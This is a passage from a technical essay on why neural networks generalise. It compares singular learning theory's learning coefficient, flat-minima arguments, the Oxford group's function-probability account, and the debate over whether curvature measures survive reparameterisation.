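The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the parameters stay in a bounded region, and the log-probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters. ReLU networks violate the last assumption because the rectifier has a kink. Murfet and colleagues replaced the rectifier with a smooth analytic approximation in their 21-parameter networks and got estimates of λ within 0.004 of the originals, so the kink probably matters little.

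The choice of prior can matter more. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at singularities, so it removes the advantage they give a singular model. Watanabe notes that λ is at least d/2 with this prior.

The generalisation error follows from the free energy. Free energy is also the total cost of predicting the examples one at a time, updating the posterior after each. The expected cost of the next example is the difference between the free energies for n + 1 and n examples. Subtracting the unavoidable uncertainty in the data leaves λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is close to λ/n. If the model can represent the truth, the expected Bayes generalisation error is therefore

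E[G] ≈ λ/n

Setting λ = ½ in this formula gives the expected extra loss of 1/(2n) from the previous section's textbook case of a single weight, where the curvature also cancelled out.

If the example image network were regular, the formula would give an error of about 12 nats per image, much worse than the 2.3 nats for random guessing. For an error of 0.1 nats with 50,000 images, λ would have to be 5,000, less than 1% of the regular value.

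### Averages and single networks

The λ/n formula applies to a Bayesian learner that averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability, not to the single setting that SGD finds. The setting that best fits the training data has error C/n, where C is the expected maximum of a random process over the set of minima. C equals λ in a regular model but is usually larger in a singular one, because a whole curve or surface of settings fits the truth equally well. Choosing the best fit to the training data selects the part of that set that best matches the noise, while averaging cancels some of the noise's effect.

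Murfet and colleagues compared the two on small networks with three inputs and three outputs. Another network of the same kind generated the data, so the model could represent the function that produced it. They fixed the early layers at their trained values, averaged over the weights of the last two layers, and fitted the error as a constant divided by n. Averaging reduced the constant by 9% to 58% across the four architectures they tried.

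They also tested the Laplace approximation, which gave errors at least ten times higher than the other methods. It did badly even on the last layer alone, where they expected it to be valid, so singularity cannot be the only reason it failed.

Even if SGD sampled exactly from the posterior, a single trained network would do worse on average than the λ/n formula suggests. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) distinguishes the Gibbs loss, which is the average loss of networks drawn from the posterior, from the Bayes loss, which is the loss of their averaged prediction. In a regular model that contains the truth, the expected error is d/n for a single drawn network and d/(2n) for the averaged prediction.

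### When the assumptions fail

No setting of a real network exactly matches the true distribution of photographs or text, so the error levels off at K₀, the distance between the truth and the best available setting. The formula becomes K₀ + λ/n, and the learning coefficient λ affects only the second term, which shrinks as the amount of data grows.

Watanabe's theorems also need a condition called relatively finite variance. It requires all the best settings to give the same distribution, and it limits how noisy the comparison between the best setting and any other can be. If f is the log of the best setting's probability for a random example divided by the other setting's, the average of f² must be at most a fixed multiple of the average of f. The condition always holds if the model is regular or contains the true distribution. If the model is singular and doesn't contain the true distribution,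 the condition can fail, and the free energy then behaves differently. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

Murfet and colleagues suggest that the power laws in language-model training, where the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, may come from this unrealisable case, but they leave this as an open problem.

Another difficulty is that the theorems describe a network of fixed size as the number of examples, n, goes to infinity, while real datasets are finite. Murfet stresses in the AXRP interview that the geometry in these theorems is that of the population loss, but a network trains on the training loss. The two can be very different, as the random-label experiment shows. When labels are random, the best prediction for any image is a probability of 1/10 for every class, which a network can produce by giving all classes the same score.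 With enough examples, there would be too many labels to memorise, and the posterior would concentrate on settings that make this prediction. The networks in the experiment had 50,000 labels and memorised them instead.

Watanabe's theory describes the limit of infinite data. What counts as a large sample depends on the model, and Watanabe himself writes that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* nonetheless plays this problem down, on the grounds that a few trillion training tokens is much closer to infinity than to zero. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also calls the theory inherently asymptotic, and develops bounds that use the learning coefficient λ at finite sample sizes.

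### Competition between basins

A network's loss landscape can have several low regions with different losses L and learning coefficients λ. Watanabe shows that, with n training examples, the posterior concentrates in the region with the lowest nL + λ log n. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n, so the posterior can favour a simpler region with higher loss when the dataset is small, then shift to a more complex region with lower loss as more data is added.

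Suppose one basin has a loss 0.001 higher than another's but a learning coefficient 5 lower. The worse fit reduces the simpler basin's log posterior odds by 0.001n, and its lower learning coefficient raises them by 5 log n. Ignoring smaller terms, the posterior odds are as follows.

| Training examples | Cost of the worse fit (nats) | Cost of the extra complexity (nats) | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
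| 5,000 | 5 | 42.6 | 2 × 10^16 to 1 for the simpler basin |
| 20,000 | 20 | 49.5 | 7 × 10^12 to 1 for the simpler basin |
| 50,000 | 50 | 54.1 | 60 to 1 for the simpler basin |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | Even |
| 60,000 | 60 | 55.0 | 150 to 1 for the more complex basin |
| 100,000 | 100 | 57.6 | 3 × 10^18 to 1 for the more complex basin |

Most of the posterior probability moves from one basin to the other between 50,000 and 60,000 examples. Watanabe calls this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. In a regular model the posterior just narrows around a single point.

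The crossing point is less precise than it appears in the table. A difference of 10 nats in the bounded terms, which include curvature, would move it to about 43,400 or 65,500. Murfet similarly says in the interview that unknown lower-order terms could in principle prevent the jumps in real systems, even small ones.

The basin with the most posterior probability does not always predict best. A Bayesian learner confined to one basin has an expected loss of L + λ/n, so in this example the more complex basin predicts better once 5/n is below 0.001, which happens above 5,000 examples. From there until about 54,500 examples, the posterior concentrates in the basin that predicts worse. At 20,000 examples, that basin's expected loss is higher by 0.00075 nats per example. Watanabe notes more generally that the region of lowest free energy can differ from the region of lowest generalisation error.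 A Bayesian preference for low λ therefore favours simplicity more strongly than good prediction requires.

### Why the exponent outweighs curvature

Murfet and colleagues separate the effects of λ and curvature with a case where both are easy to calculate. Suppose that near a minimum the loss is c₁w₁² + … + c_k w_k², with only k of the d parameters involved. Then

V(ε) ∝ ε^(k/2) / √(c₁c₂…c_k)

The number of curved directions sets the exponent, and the amount of curvature affects only the constant. In the free energy, the exponent contributes (k/2) log n and the curvature contributes ½(log c₁ + … + log c_k), which doesn't grow with n. Reducing the curvature of one direction by a factor of 100 lowers the free energy by 2.3 nats regardless of the amount of data, the same 3.3 bits as in the description-length argument. Making that direction completely flat removes ½ log n, which is 5.4 nats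 at 50,000 examples and 10.4 at a billion.

With little data, curvature can still matter more than λ. On the same square, a very shallow bowl, 0.001(a² + b²), has a low-loss area of 0.314 at ε = 10⁻⁴, larger than the 0.224 for the cross. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the bowl's area is 0.00314, a tenth of the cross's. The bowl still has λ = 1, so its area is always smaller than the cross's for small enough ε.

This is a problem for the original flat-minima argument, because Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured a region at only one tolerated error. Murfet and colleagues divide the volume at tolerance ε by ε^(d/2), which is how the volume scales for a bowl in d dimensions. If every direction is curved, the ratio depends only on curvature and is a sensible measure of flatness. If some directions are flat, the ratio changes with the tolerance, so the choice of tolerance can decide which of two minima looks simpler.

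The claim that wide, low-curvature regions generalise better is closer to the flat-minima hypothesis than to singular learning theory, although it is a common summary of the latter. In the two-weight model with target zero, the point (10, 0) has a curvature of 200 in its steep direction and λ = ½. The shallow bowl has a curvature of 0.002 in every direction and λ = 1. Measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, (10, 0) is 100,000 times sharper than the bowl, but it has the lower learning coefficient.

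In singular learning theory, Bayesian predictions have a lower expected error when the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks more slowly as the loss tolerance falls. This result concerns averages over a posterior, so it doesn't imply that the flatter of two trained networks will do better on a test set.

The two accounts overlap in practice. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* opens by denying that broad basins are the whole explanation, but later concedes that small Hessian eigenvalues are probably a useful guide to how well a particular network generalises. This is to be expected because, with n examples, differences in loss much smaller than 1/n barely affect the posterior. If a weight can move by up to 1, a curvature below about 2/n is effectively zero. For 50,000 examples, a direction with curvature below 0.00004 therefore adds almost nothing to the network's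 complexity, even if it is not exactly flat.

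## The case that simple functions, not flat minima, explain generalisation

Many weight settings can make a network compute the same function, and its test error depends only on that function. Ard Louis, Chris Mingard and their colleagues at Oxford therefore explain generalisation by the functions that networks learn. They argue that simple functions take up far more of parameter space than complex ones, so training usually finds a simple one, and that simple functions predict well because the patterns in real data are mostly simple. On this account, flatness is at most a sign of a simple function, since the loss is usually flat around weight settings when many of them compute the same function.

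### How often random weights give each function

The parameter-function map M takes each setting w of the weights to the function that the network then computes. P(f) is the probability of getting the function f from random weights, usually drawn from the distribution that training starts from:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(w) = f] p(w) dw

Here p(w) is the density of the random weights, and the bracket is 1 if w gives f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the share of parameter space, weighted by p, that gives f. Rescaling a network's weights without changing its function leaves P(f) the same.

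Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, measured P(f) for a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. (This is not the Zhang who ran the random-label experiment.) The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. The network has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and can express almost all of them. The team drew random weights 10^8 times and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be below 1 in 10^22. But some came up often enough for the team to estimate their probabilities, and the most likely were the constant functions, which give 0 for every input or 1 for every input.

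The team also trained the network with SGD and measured sharpness for the 1,000 functions that training produced most often. Functions with higher P(f) had flatter minima, and the constant functions had the flattest.

The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Nobody can calculate it in general, so researchers use substitutes, such as how far a compression algorithm can shrink the list of outputs. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Louis reported in 2018 that P(f) falls exponentially as such measures rise. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, writes the relation as

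P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f))

If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit on a function's probability but roughly doubles the number of functions, so complex functions do not collectively outweigh simple ones. Increasing the variance of the initial weights can push a below 1. If a is 0.9 and the limit is tight, all the 200-bit functions together are about 1,000 times as probable as all the 100-bit ones. Mingard found that networks in this regime, which he calls chaotic, generalise poorly. This is better evidence than a correlation because he deliberately weakened the preference for simplicity and generalisation got worse.

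The relation only sets an upper limit on a function's probability, so a function with a short program can still be improbable. Mingard also analyses a toy network that corresponds exactly to logical formulas made of ANDs joined by ORs, and proves that its P(f) favours functions with short formulas. Simplicity therefore has to be judged relative to the network. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, can be computed in one line of code, but its shortest formula of this kind for seven inputs has 64 terms.

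### From P(f) to test error

If we draw random weights until the network fits every training example, the chance of ending with a particular function f that fits is P(f), the probability that a single draw gives f, divided by the total probability of all the functions that fit. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2021 that SGD finds each function with roughly this probability, although this may not hold generally.

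A bound that David McAllester published in 1998 connects P(f) to the error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every function that fits them all has a true error of at most

[ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / n

With 5,000 examples and δ at 0.01, a function with P(f) = 10^−200 has an error of at most 9.3%. For P(f) = 10^−2,000 the limit is 92%, which is too high to be useful. The bound holds for any P chosen before seeing the data, and the 5,000-bit description in the argument for flat minima is the case P(f) = 2^−5,000. Both arguments favour solutions that take few bits to specify, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber count the bits needed to specify the weights around one minimum, while the Oxford group counts those needed to specify the function, wherever it occurs in parameter space.

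### Changing the optimiser

If P(f) causes good generalisation and flatness is only a sign of it, some change to training should alter flatness without altering P(f). Zhang, Reid and colleagues looked for such a change on two image tasks: telling the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in the MNIST dataset, with 500 training images, and telling cars from cats in CIFAR10, with 5,000. They needed networks that fitted these images perfectly but differed in test accuracy, so they added mislabelled images to the training set, from none up to the number of correctly labelled ones. The more they added, the worse the network did on new images.

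With plain SGD, flatter networks tended to have better test accuracy, but with a lot of scatter. The relation between log P(f) and test accuracy was much tighter. Switching a small fully connected network to Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, or to Entropy-SGD, which explicitly rewards flat regions, hardly changed test accuracy or its relation to P(f), but the correlation between test accuracy and flatness broke down. The result was the same for all three measures of sharpness: Keskar's, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, and the product of the 50 largest eigenvalues.

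Sharpness also changed when the function did not. The small network reached perfect training accuracy on MNIST after 140 passes through the data, and the team trained it for another 1,000. P(f) stayed constant, but sharpness kept falling because the network became more confident in the same answers.

The comparison gives P(f) an advantage in predicting test accuracy. The team defined each function by its answers on the training and test images together, so they calculated P(f) using the network's answers on the test images, though not the correct labels for those images. They calculated sharpness from the loss during training. They also could not sample P(f) for image networks, so they estimated it with a Gaussian process, the model that such networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide. The breakdown was also milder for a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR10, and it did not occur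 with full-batch gradient descent.

Zhang, Reid and colleagues distinguish between why large networks generalise at all and why one good network does a few points better than another. They answer the first question with P(f). Keskar's comparison of batch sizes concerns the second, where flatness could still matter.

### A preprint that rejects flatness altogether

*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), a preprint, argues that flatness cannot cause generalisation. Rewriting a network's weights can make its Hessian a hundred times larger without changing any prediction, and the preprint concludes that a quantity that can be changed this way does not cause anything. This is a good objection to the raw Hessian, but the conclusion is too strong, because *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) both propose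 measures of flatness designed to be unaffected by at least some rewritings.

The preprint's alternative is "weakness", the volume of completions compatible with the learned function. Roughly, a weaker function allows more possibilities for cases the learner has not seen. Like P(f), weakness depends on what the network does, not on how its weights are parameterised. However, weakness is a volume of possible behaviours, whereas P(f) is a volume of weights.

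The main experiment compared 100 networks with the same architecture and training. On MNIST, the correlation with generalisation was 0.374 for weakness and −0.226 for sharpness, and simplicity had no detectable relation to generalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with images of clothing, the correlation for weakness was 0.384, and simplicity was somewhat predictive.

These correlations are modest, since 0.374 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The reported sharpness correlation also has the sign that the flat-minima account predicts, with sharper networks generalising worse, and chance alone would produce one that large only about 2% of the time in a sample of 100. A hundred networks are probably too few to establish that weakness is the better predictor.

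The preprint also reports that an effect of batch size on generalisation shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 MNIST images to 0.02% with 60,000. It infers that flatness is a confounder, because the predictive power of flatness depends on the amount of data. But all the explanations in dispute predict effects that shrink with more data. Both McAllester's bound and the λ/n formula have n in the denominator. The preprint also claims proofs about weakness, but it is best read as a proposal until reviewers and other groups have checked the work.

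### Skalse's objection to singular learning theory

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse, who worked on P(f) with Mingard and Louis, accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks generalise. A Bayesian learner's predictions beyond its training data depend on its prior over weights and its parameter-function map. The theorems hold for a very wide range of both, including combinations that would do badly on real problems. A preference for low λ therefore helps only if the functions with low λ resemble those that generate real data, which the theorems do not guarantee.

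Skalse illustrates this with a model that has 15 weights and fits polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). The constant function is the more sensible guess, but Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower λ because it leaves more of the weights free to move.

The example does not quite work. If all the data lie at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, and every solution has λ = ½. If the inputs vary enough to fix all five coefficients, λ is 5/2 for both functions. They then differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so x⁴ still has an advantage, but only through the much weaker log log n term.

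A smaller example shows that whether the simpler function has the lower λ depends on how the weights enter the formula. The model f(x) = (1 − ab²)x can express the same functions as the earlier model ab²x, but the two values of λ are swapped, so λ is ½ for the target zero and ¼ for the target x.

In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet accepted that such models exist. He replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting of the weights, which is different from the complexity of the function itself. Skalse conceded that his polynomial is artificial and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he thinks this link has to come from facts about the networks' parameter-function map, and that once those facts are established, λ isn't needed to explain generalisation.

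Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the map. Foré is right that the learning coefficient λ depends on both, as well as on the true distribution, so changing any of them can change λ and the predicted error λ/n. The λ/n formula correctly predicts that the (1 − ab²)x model will learn the target x with less error than the target zero, so this model is not a counterexample to the formula.

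His reply does not explain why λ should be low for photographs or text, which is the part Skalse cares about. Murfet made the same distinction. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, subject to doubts about infinite data and SGD, but that it does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. The theory reduces that question to why neural networks have low λ on such data, which he called an open question. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better.

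Another commenter suggested how the gap might be closed. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and a network with four is learning from it, the learner has a spare unit, which gives its weights extra freedom and lowers λ. Data from small networks would then be easy for large ones to learn. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small network. His own account needs a similar assumption, that real problems tend to have simple solutions, and he says no one can prove it mathematically.

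Foré's reply also relies on a formula that holds in the limit of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that for models with many parameters, the approximation could be very far off at realistic amounts of data. Skalse adds that the limit is uninteresting, because classical theory already shows that any learner with finite VC dimension will generalise given enough data if it minimises its training error. That undersells the λ/n formula, which predicts the average error, while the classical theorems bound only the worst case.

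Skalse also doubts that the posterior concentrates where valleys cross. The losses min(|a|, |b|) and a²b² are both zero along the a and b axes, but min(|a|, |b|) has kinks, so it isn't analytic. On the square from −1 to 1, only about a tenth of its low-loss region has both weights within 0.1 of zero, however small the tolerance that defines low loss. For a²b², the share is 55% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and 69% at 10⁻¹², and it keeps rising as the tolerance shrinks. ReLU networks have kinks too, but smoothing out the kinks barely changed λ in the small networks that Murfet and colleagues tested.

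The essay *My impression of singular learning theory* and its comments discuss what λ adds to P(f). The two are closely related, since P(f) is the size of a volume of weights and λ is the rate at which such a volume shrinks. In the two-weight model with target zero, every point on the cross computes the same function, so P(f) does not distinguish between them, while singular learning theory singles out the origin. This distinction doesn't affect predictions if training ends exactly on the cross. But if training ends 0.1 away in both weights, the network computes 0.01x near the origin and 0.11x near (0, 1), so the same deviation causes a smaller error near the origin.

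### Whether neural networks are special

Wilson agrees that a preference for simplicity explains generalisation, but thinks many kinds of model can have one. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias. The traditional way to avoid overfitting is to restrict the model, for example by allowing only polynomials of degree three. A soft bias would instead allow degree 500 and penalise the higher powers, so that the model uses them only when it needs them to fit the data. With such a bias, a very flexible model can still have a good PAC-Bayes bound.

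Skalse expects a polynomial of degree 500,000, fitted to 50,000 points, to predict badly, whereas a network with as many parameters does well on 50,000 images of digits. A commenter pointed out that polynomials often behave like networks. In many regression tasks, once a polynomial is flexible enough to fit every point, adding higher powers improves its predictions. This is part of a pattern known as double descent, and it supports Wilson's view that the behaviour is not unique to deep learning.

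Wilson does treat some features of neural networks as relatively distinctive, including their ability to learn their own representations of the data and to work across many kinds of problem. A soft bias also has to favour the right functions. Skalse's 15-weight polynomial has a soft bias too, but it favours x⁴ over a constant.

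## Whether curvature depends on how a network is written down

Rescaling a network's weights can make the loss around them much steeper without changing the network's function or its P(f). *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) used this to argue that the usual measures of flatness cannot explain generalisation.

### Making a minimum sharper without changing the network

Multiplying a ReLU layer's incoming weights by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the test error unchanged. But this rescaling divides second derivatives with respect to the incoming weights by α² and multiplies those with respect to the outgoing weights by α². A large or small enough α can therefore make the largest Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

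In the two-weight model with loss (ab − 1)², the same rescaling moves a point along the hyperbola ab = 1. The Hessian there has rows (2b², 2) and (2, 2a²), so its eigenvalues are zero along the hyperbola and 2(a² + b²) across it. The nonzero eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1), though the network computes f(x) = x at both points.

Keskar's measure, the largest rise in loss within a small region around the weights, has the same problem. Within a distance of 0.1 from (1, 1), the loss reaches at most 0.021. Moving the same distance from (10, 0.1) can set b to zero, which makes the network output zero for every input and raises the loss to 1. Dinh and colleagues apply the same trick more generally. They shrink one layer until the region includes the point where all of that layer's weights are zero, so the measured sharpness is at least the loss from predicting a constant. They could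 not find a similar trick for Keskar's other version, which perturbs the weights only within a random subspace.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's measure, the volume of the connected low-loss region, fails in the opposite direction because it can be infinite. In the two-weight model with a tolerance of ε, the part of that region between a = 1 and a = 10 has an area of about 2√ε × log 10. The part between a = 10 and a = 100 has the same area, as does the part covering each further factor of ten, so the total is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer's weights are all zero, so all those minima are equally flat by this definition.

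Counting steep directions instead of measuring only the steepest does not help much. In a deep network, shrinking the weights in every layer except the one with the fewest weights, and enlarging that layer's weights to compensate, makes many of the Hessian's eigenvalues large at once. If the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has k weights, at least r − k eigenvalues can be made to exceed any chosen value.

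ReLU rescaling can sharpen a minimum without limit, but it can't always flatten one. In the two-weight model, the curvature 2(a² + b²) never falls below 4 on the hyperbola. Other ways of writing a network remove this lower limit. Weight normalisation, a common training technique, replaces a weight vector w with a length s and a direction v/‖v‖. The length of v has no effect on the function, so doubling v divides the curvature with respect to v by four. Rescaling v can therefore make the minimum look as flat or as sharp as one wants.

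### What the objection refutes

The objection rules out any universal law that predicts test error from raw curvature alone. For every network that generalises badly, there is one that generalises well and has a larger Hessian eigenvalue, because rescaling a good network's weights can increase the eigenvalue without changing the function the network computes.

This dependence doesn't rule out a correlation between flatness and generalisation among the networks that training reaches. Dinh and colleagues themselves say that well-generalising minima found in practice tend to be flatter. Where training ends on the hyperbola depends on the step size and the starting weights. With large steps, gradient descent cannot settle on the sharper parts, because of the stability limit described earlier. With very small steps, it keeps a² − b² constant, so the starting weights determine where on the curve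 it ends. The starts (0.6, 0.5) and (3, 0.1) both compute 0.3x, and both runs end at f(x) = x, but the first ends with a curvature of 4.01 and the second with 18.4.

So if an experimenter starts all the networks at the same scale, differences in raw curvature may tell us something about the functions they learned. If the starting scales differ, the same measurement partly records the initialisation. (How strong the correlation is in real networks is a separate question, which comes later.)

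Dinh and colleagues attribute the problem to the step from description length to flatness. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound does not change if both distributions move to the new coordinates together. To get the same bound at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), one would add ten times as much noise to a and a tenth as much to b, and rescale the reference distribution in the same way. Using equal noise on every weight is a choice about coordinates, and curvature depends on that choice. The equal-noise bound is still valid at (10, 0.1), but it is looser, which does not make the network worse.

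### Measures that survive rescaling

The simplest fix is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size. Sharpness measured this way is usually called adaptive sharpness, and Jungmin Kwon and colleagues based a version of SAM on it in 2021. If we start on the hyperbola and increase a by a fraction s and b by a fraction t, the loss becomes ((1 + s)(1 + t) − 1)², which is about (s + t)² for small changes. This doesn't depend on a or b, so the largest eigenvalue for proportional changes is 4 at every point on the curve, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

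*Relative Flatness and Generalization*, by Henning Petzka, Michael Kamp and colleagues, combines the size of the weights with the Hessian in a different way. Choose one layer of the network, and let w_s be the row of weights into its unit s. Let H_{s,s'} be the block of the Hessian with the second derivatives of the training loss for one weight from row s and one from row s'. Relative flatness is

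κ = Σ_{s,s'} ⟨w_s, w_s'⟩ · Tr(H_{s,s'})

where the sum runs over all pairs of units in the layer, ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum. For a layer with a single unit, κ is the squared length of its weights times the trace of its Hessian. In the two-weight model, choosing the layer with b gives b² × 2a² = 2, and choosing the layer with a gives a² × 2b² = 2, at every point on the hyperbola.

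For linear regression with squared error, the Hessian is the same at every setting of the weights, so raw curvature can't distinguish one solution from another. In this case, κ is a constant times ‖w‖², the penalty used in ridge regression. κ is also linked to perturbations of the features entering the layer, which matters for the later question about activations.

κ is unchanged when one whole layer grows by a factor and another shrinks by it. It is also unchanged when a single unit's incoming weights grow and its outgoing weights shrink, with one exception: the units that feed the chosen layer. Suppose the layer has one unit with two inputs, both weights are 1, and both second derivatives are 2. Then κ is 2 × 4 = 8. Now make the first input ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller. The second derivative for that weight becomes 200, and κ becomes 1.01 × 202, or about 204, although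 the function is the same.

Petzka and colleagues fix this by dividing each input to the layer by its spread over the training examples before computing κ. Their theorem uses the variance as the measure of spread, but the factor of ten cancels only with the standard deviation. With this step, κ is unchanged by any rescaling of single units or of layers.

Surviving rescaling is not the same as surviving every rewriting. The final layer of a classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every row of the final weight matrix W therefore raises all the scores equally and changes no prediction. This adds to the weights instead of multiplying them, so adaptive sharpness does not cancel it. The exact κ for the final layer does stay the same, but researchers have often used a cheaper upper bound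 on it:

B = ‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²)

Here h is the vector of features entering the final layer for one example, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that B can grow without limit while the predictions and the exact κ stay fixed. With two classes, one feature equal to 1, and weights of 1 and −1, both B and κ are 0.42. Adding 9 to each weight raises B to 34.4 but leaves κ at 0.42.

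The shift can also come from ordinary practice, since statisticians often fix one class's weights at zero as a reference. In the example, this gives weights of 2 and 0 and doubles B. Opazo proves that, averaged over the choice of reference class, this convention always gives exactly twice the B of weights whose mean row is zero. Subtracting the mean row before computing B gives the smallest value that any such shift can produce, so B no longer depends on the shift. In Transformers trained on modular addition, the corrected bound was still more than 100 times the exact κ.

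This matters most when B is part of the training objective, as it was in a 2025 experiment by Ting Han and colleagues on whether flatness is necessary for generalisation. Opazo built 45 pairs of networks that gave the same probabilities to within 10⁻¹⁰, though one network's B was 100 times the other's. After a single training step with B in the objective, the two networks in every pair gave different predictions. In five image classifiers trained end to end, at least one predicted probability then differed by 0.99 or more between the two networks. With the corrected bound, the predictions in each pair still matched almost to the limit of numerical precision.

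However, the hundredfold shift was deliberate. With the weights that training produced, B started only about 10–12% above its corrected value in the same five classifiers, and weight decay brought it closer. The defect, though real, may therefore have done little harm in experiments that used ordinary stored weights. The long training runs gave mixed results, so Opazo does not settle whether flatness is necessary either.

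The same work found a separate error in a 2026 robustness guarantee by Nils Philipp Walter and colleagues, which is based on B. The guarantee leaves out the slope of the loss on the grounds that the network is at a minimum. At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes for individual examples cancel out, but they need not be zero. With three copies of one input, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0, the best prediction is a 2/3 probability of label 1. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss on an example labelled 1 by more than 210 times what the formula allows.

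### What the learning coefficient keeps and discards

The LLC does not need a correction for scale. Near any point on the hyperbola, we can replace the coordinates a and b with a and u = ab − 1. The loss is then u², which depends on only one of the two coordinates, so λ is ½ with multiplicity 1 at every such point, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

The low-loss region around each point is a strip along the valley, with a width of 2√ε/√(a² + b²) at a tolerance of ε. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the strip is 0.0141 wide at (1, 1) and 0.0020 wide at (10, 0.1). Both widths shrink in proportion to √ε, so at 10⁻⁶ they are ten times narrower.

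Lau and colleagues prove that λ and m stay the same under any change of variables that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Such a change multiplies small volumes by the absolute determinant of its matrix of first derivatives. Near the minimum this factor stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, so the new low-loss volume lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε). As ε goes to zero, the new volume therefore has the same power of ε and the same power of the logarithm as V(ε), and these powers determine λ and m.

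Rewriting a network's weights can change the learning coefficient λ if the change of variables lacks a smooth inverse. For example, writing a weight θ as η³ turns the loss θ² into η⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6. The cube is smooth, but its inverse has infinite slope at zero, so the factor by which cubing scales small distances shrinks to zero there.

The number of non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at a minimum also stays the same under smooth changes of variables, although their sizes can change. In the two-weight model, the Hessian has one non-zero eigenvalue at every point on the hyperbola, and λ is half this count, or 1/2. At more degenerate minima, such as the one in Watanabe's three-parameter example, half the count is less than λ.

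The constant c in the volume law does not share this invariance. In a ball of fixed small radius, c is about seven times larger at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1), so the free energy is 2.0 nats higher at (10, 0.1), the sharper point, regardless of the number of examples. Lau and colleagues note that the curvature in c can distinguish minima with the same exponent, and that some researchers use log c as a measure of complexity.

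A penalty of 2.0 nats for a single direction is small, but a minimum that is 50 times sharper than another in 1,000 directions has a penalty of about 1,960 nats. If the sharper minimum's λ is lower by 100, that advantage is worth only about 1,080 nats with 50,000 examples, so the posterior would favour the flatter minimum despite its higher λ. The lower λ would outweigh the sharpness penalty only above about 300 million examples. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but they show why discarding c is safe in the limit of infinite data and not necessarily at realistic dataset sizes.

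Part of c is an artefact of coordinates. Rescaling (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) turns a small disc around the first point into a long thin ellipse around the second, and the low-loss areas inside the two are equal. The factor of seven appears only because we drew a disc of the same size at both points. For a Bayesian, which comparison is right depends on the prior. A prior that treats all directions alike gives the region around (1, 1) more weight. If we transform the prior to the new coordinates along with everything else, the free energy does not change. When two minima compute different functions, though, a difference in c can affect which function gets more posterior weight, and λ alone does not capture this effect.

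The theorem covers the exact LLC, not estimates made by sampling weights near a trained network. Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude, and their estimate stayed the same within its error. They had to set the sampler's step sizes by hand to match each rescaling, because the ordinary sampler would have needed impractically small steps. The test shows that the estimator can be invariant when the rescaling is known in advance, but in practice the sampler would have to adapt its step sizes as it runs.

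### Flat regions that are not minima

All these measures assume that training has reached a minimum. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found regions where training only appears to have reached one. In these regions, the incoming weights of two hidden units become nearly identical, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly.

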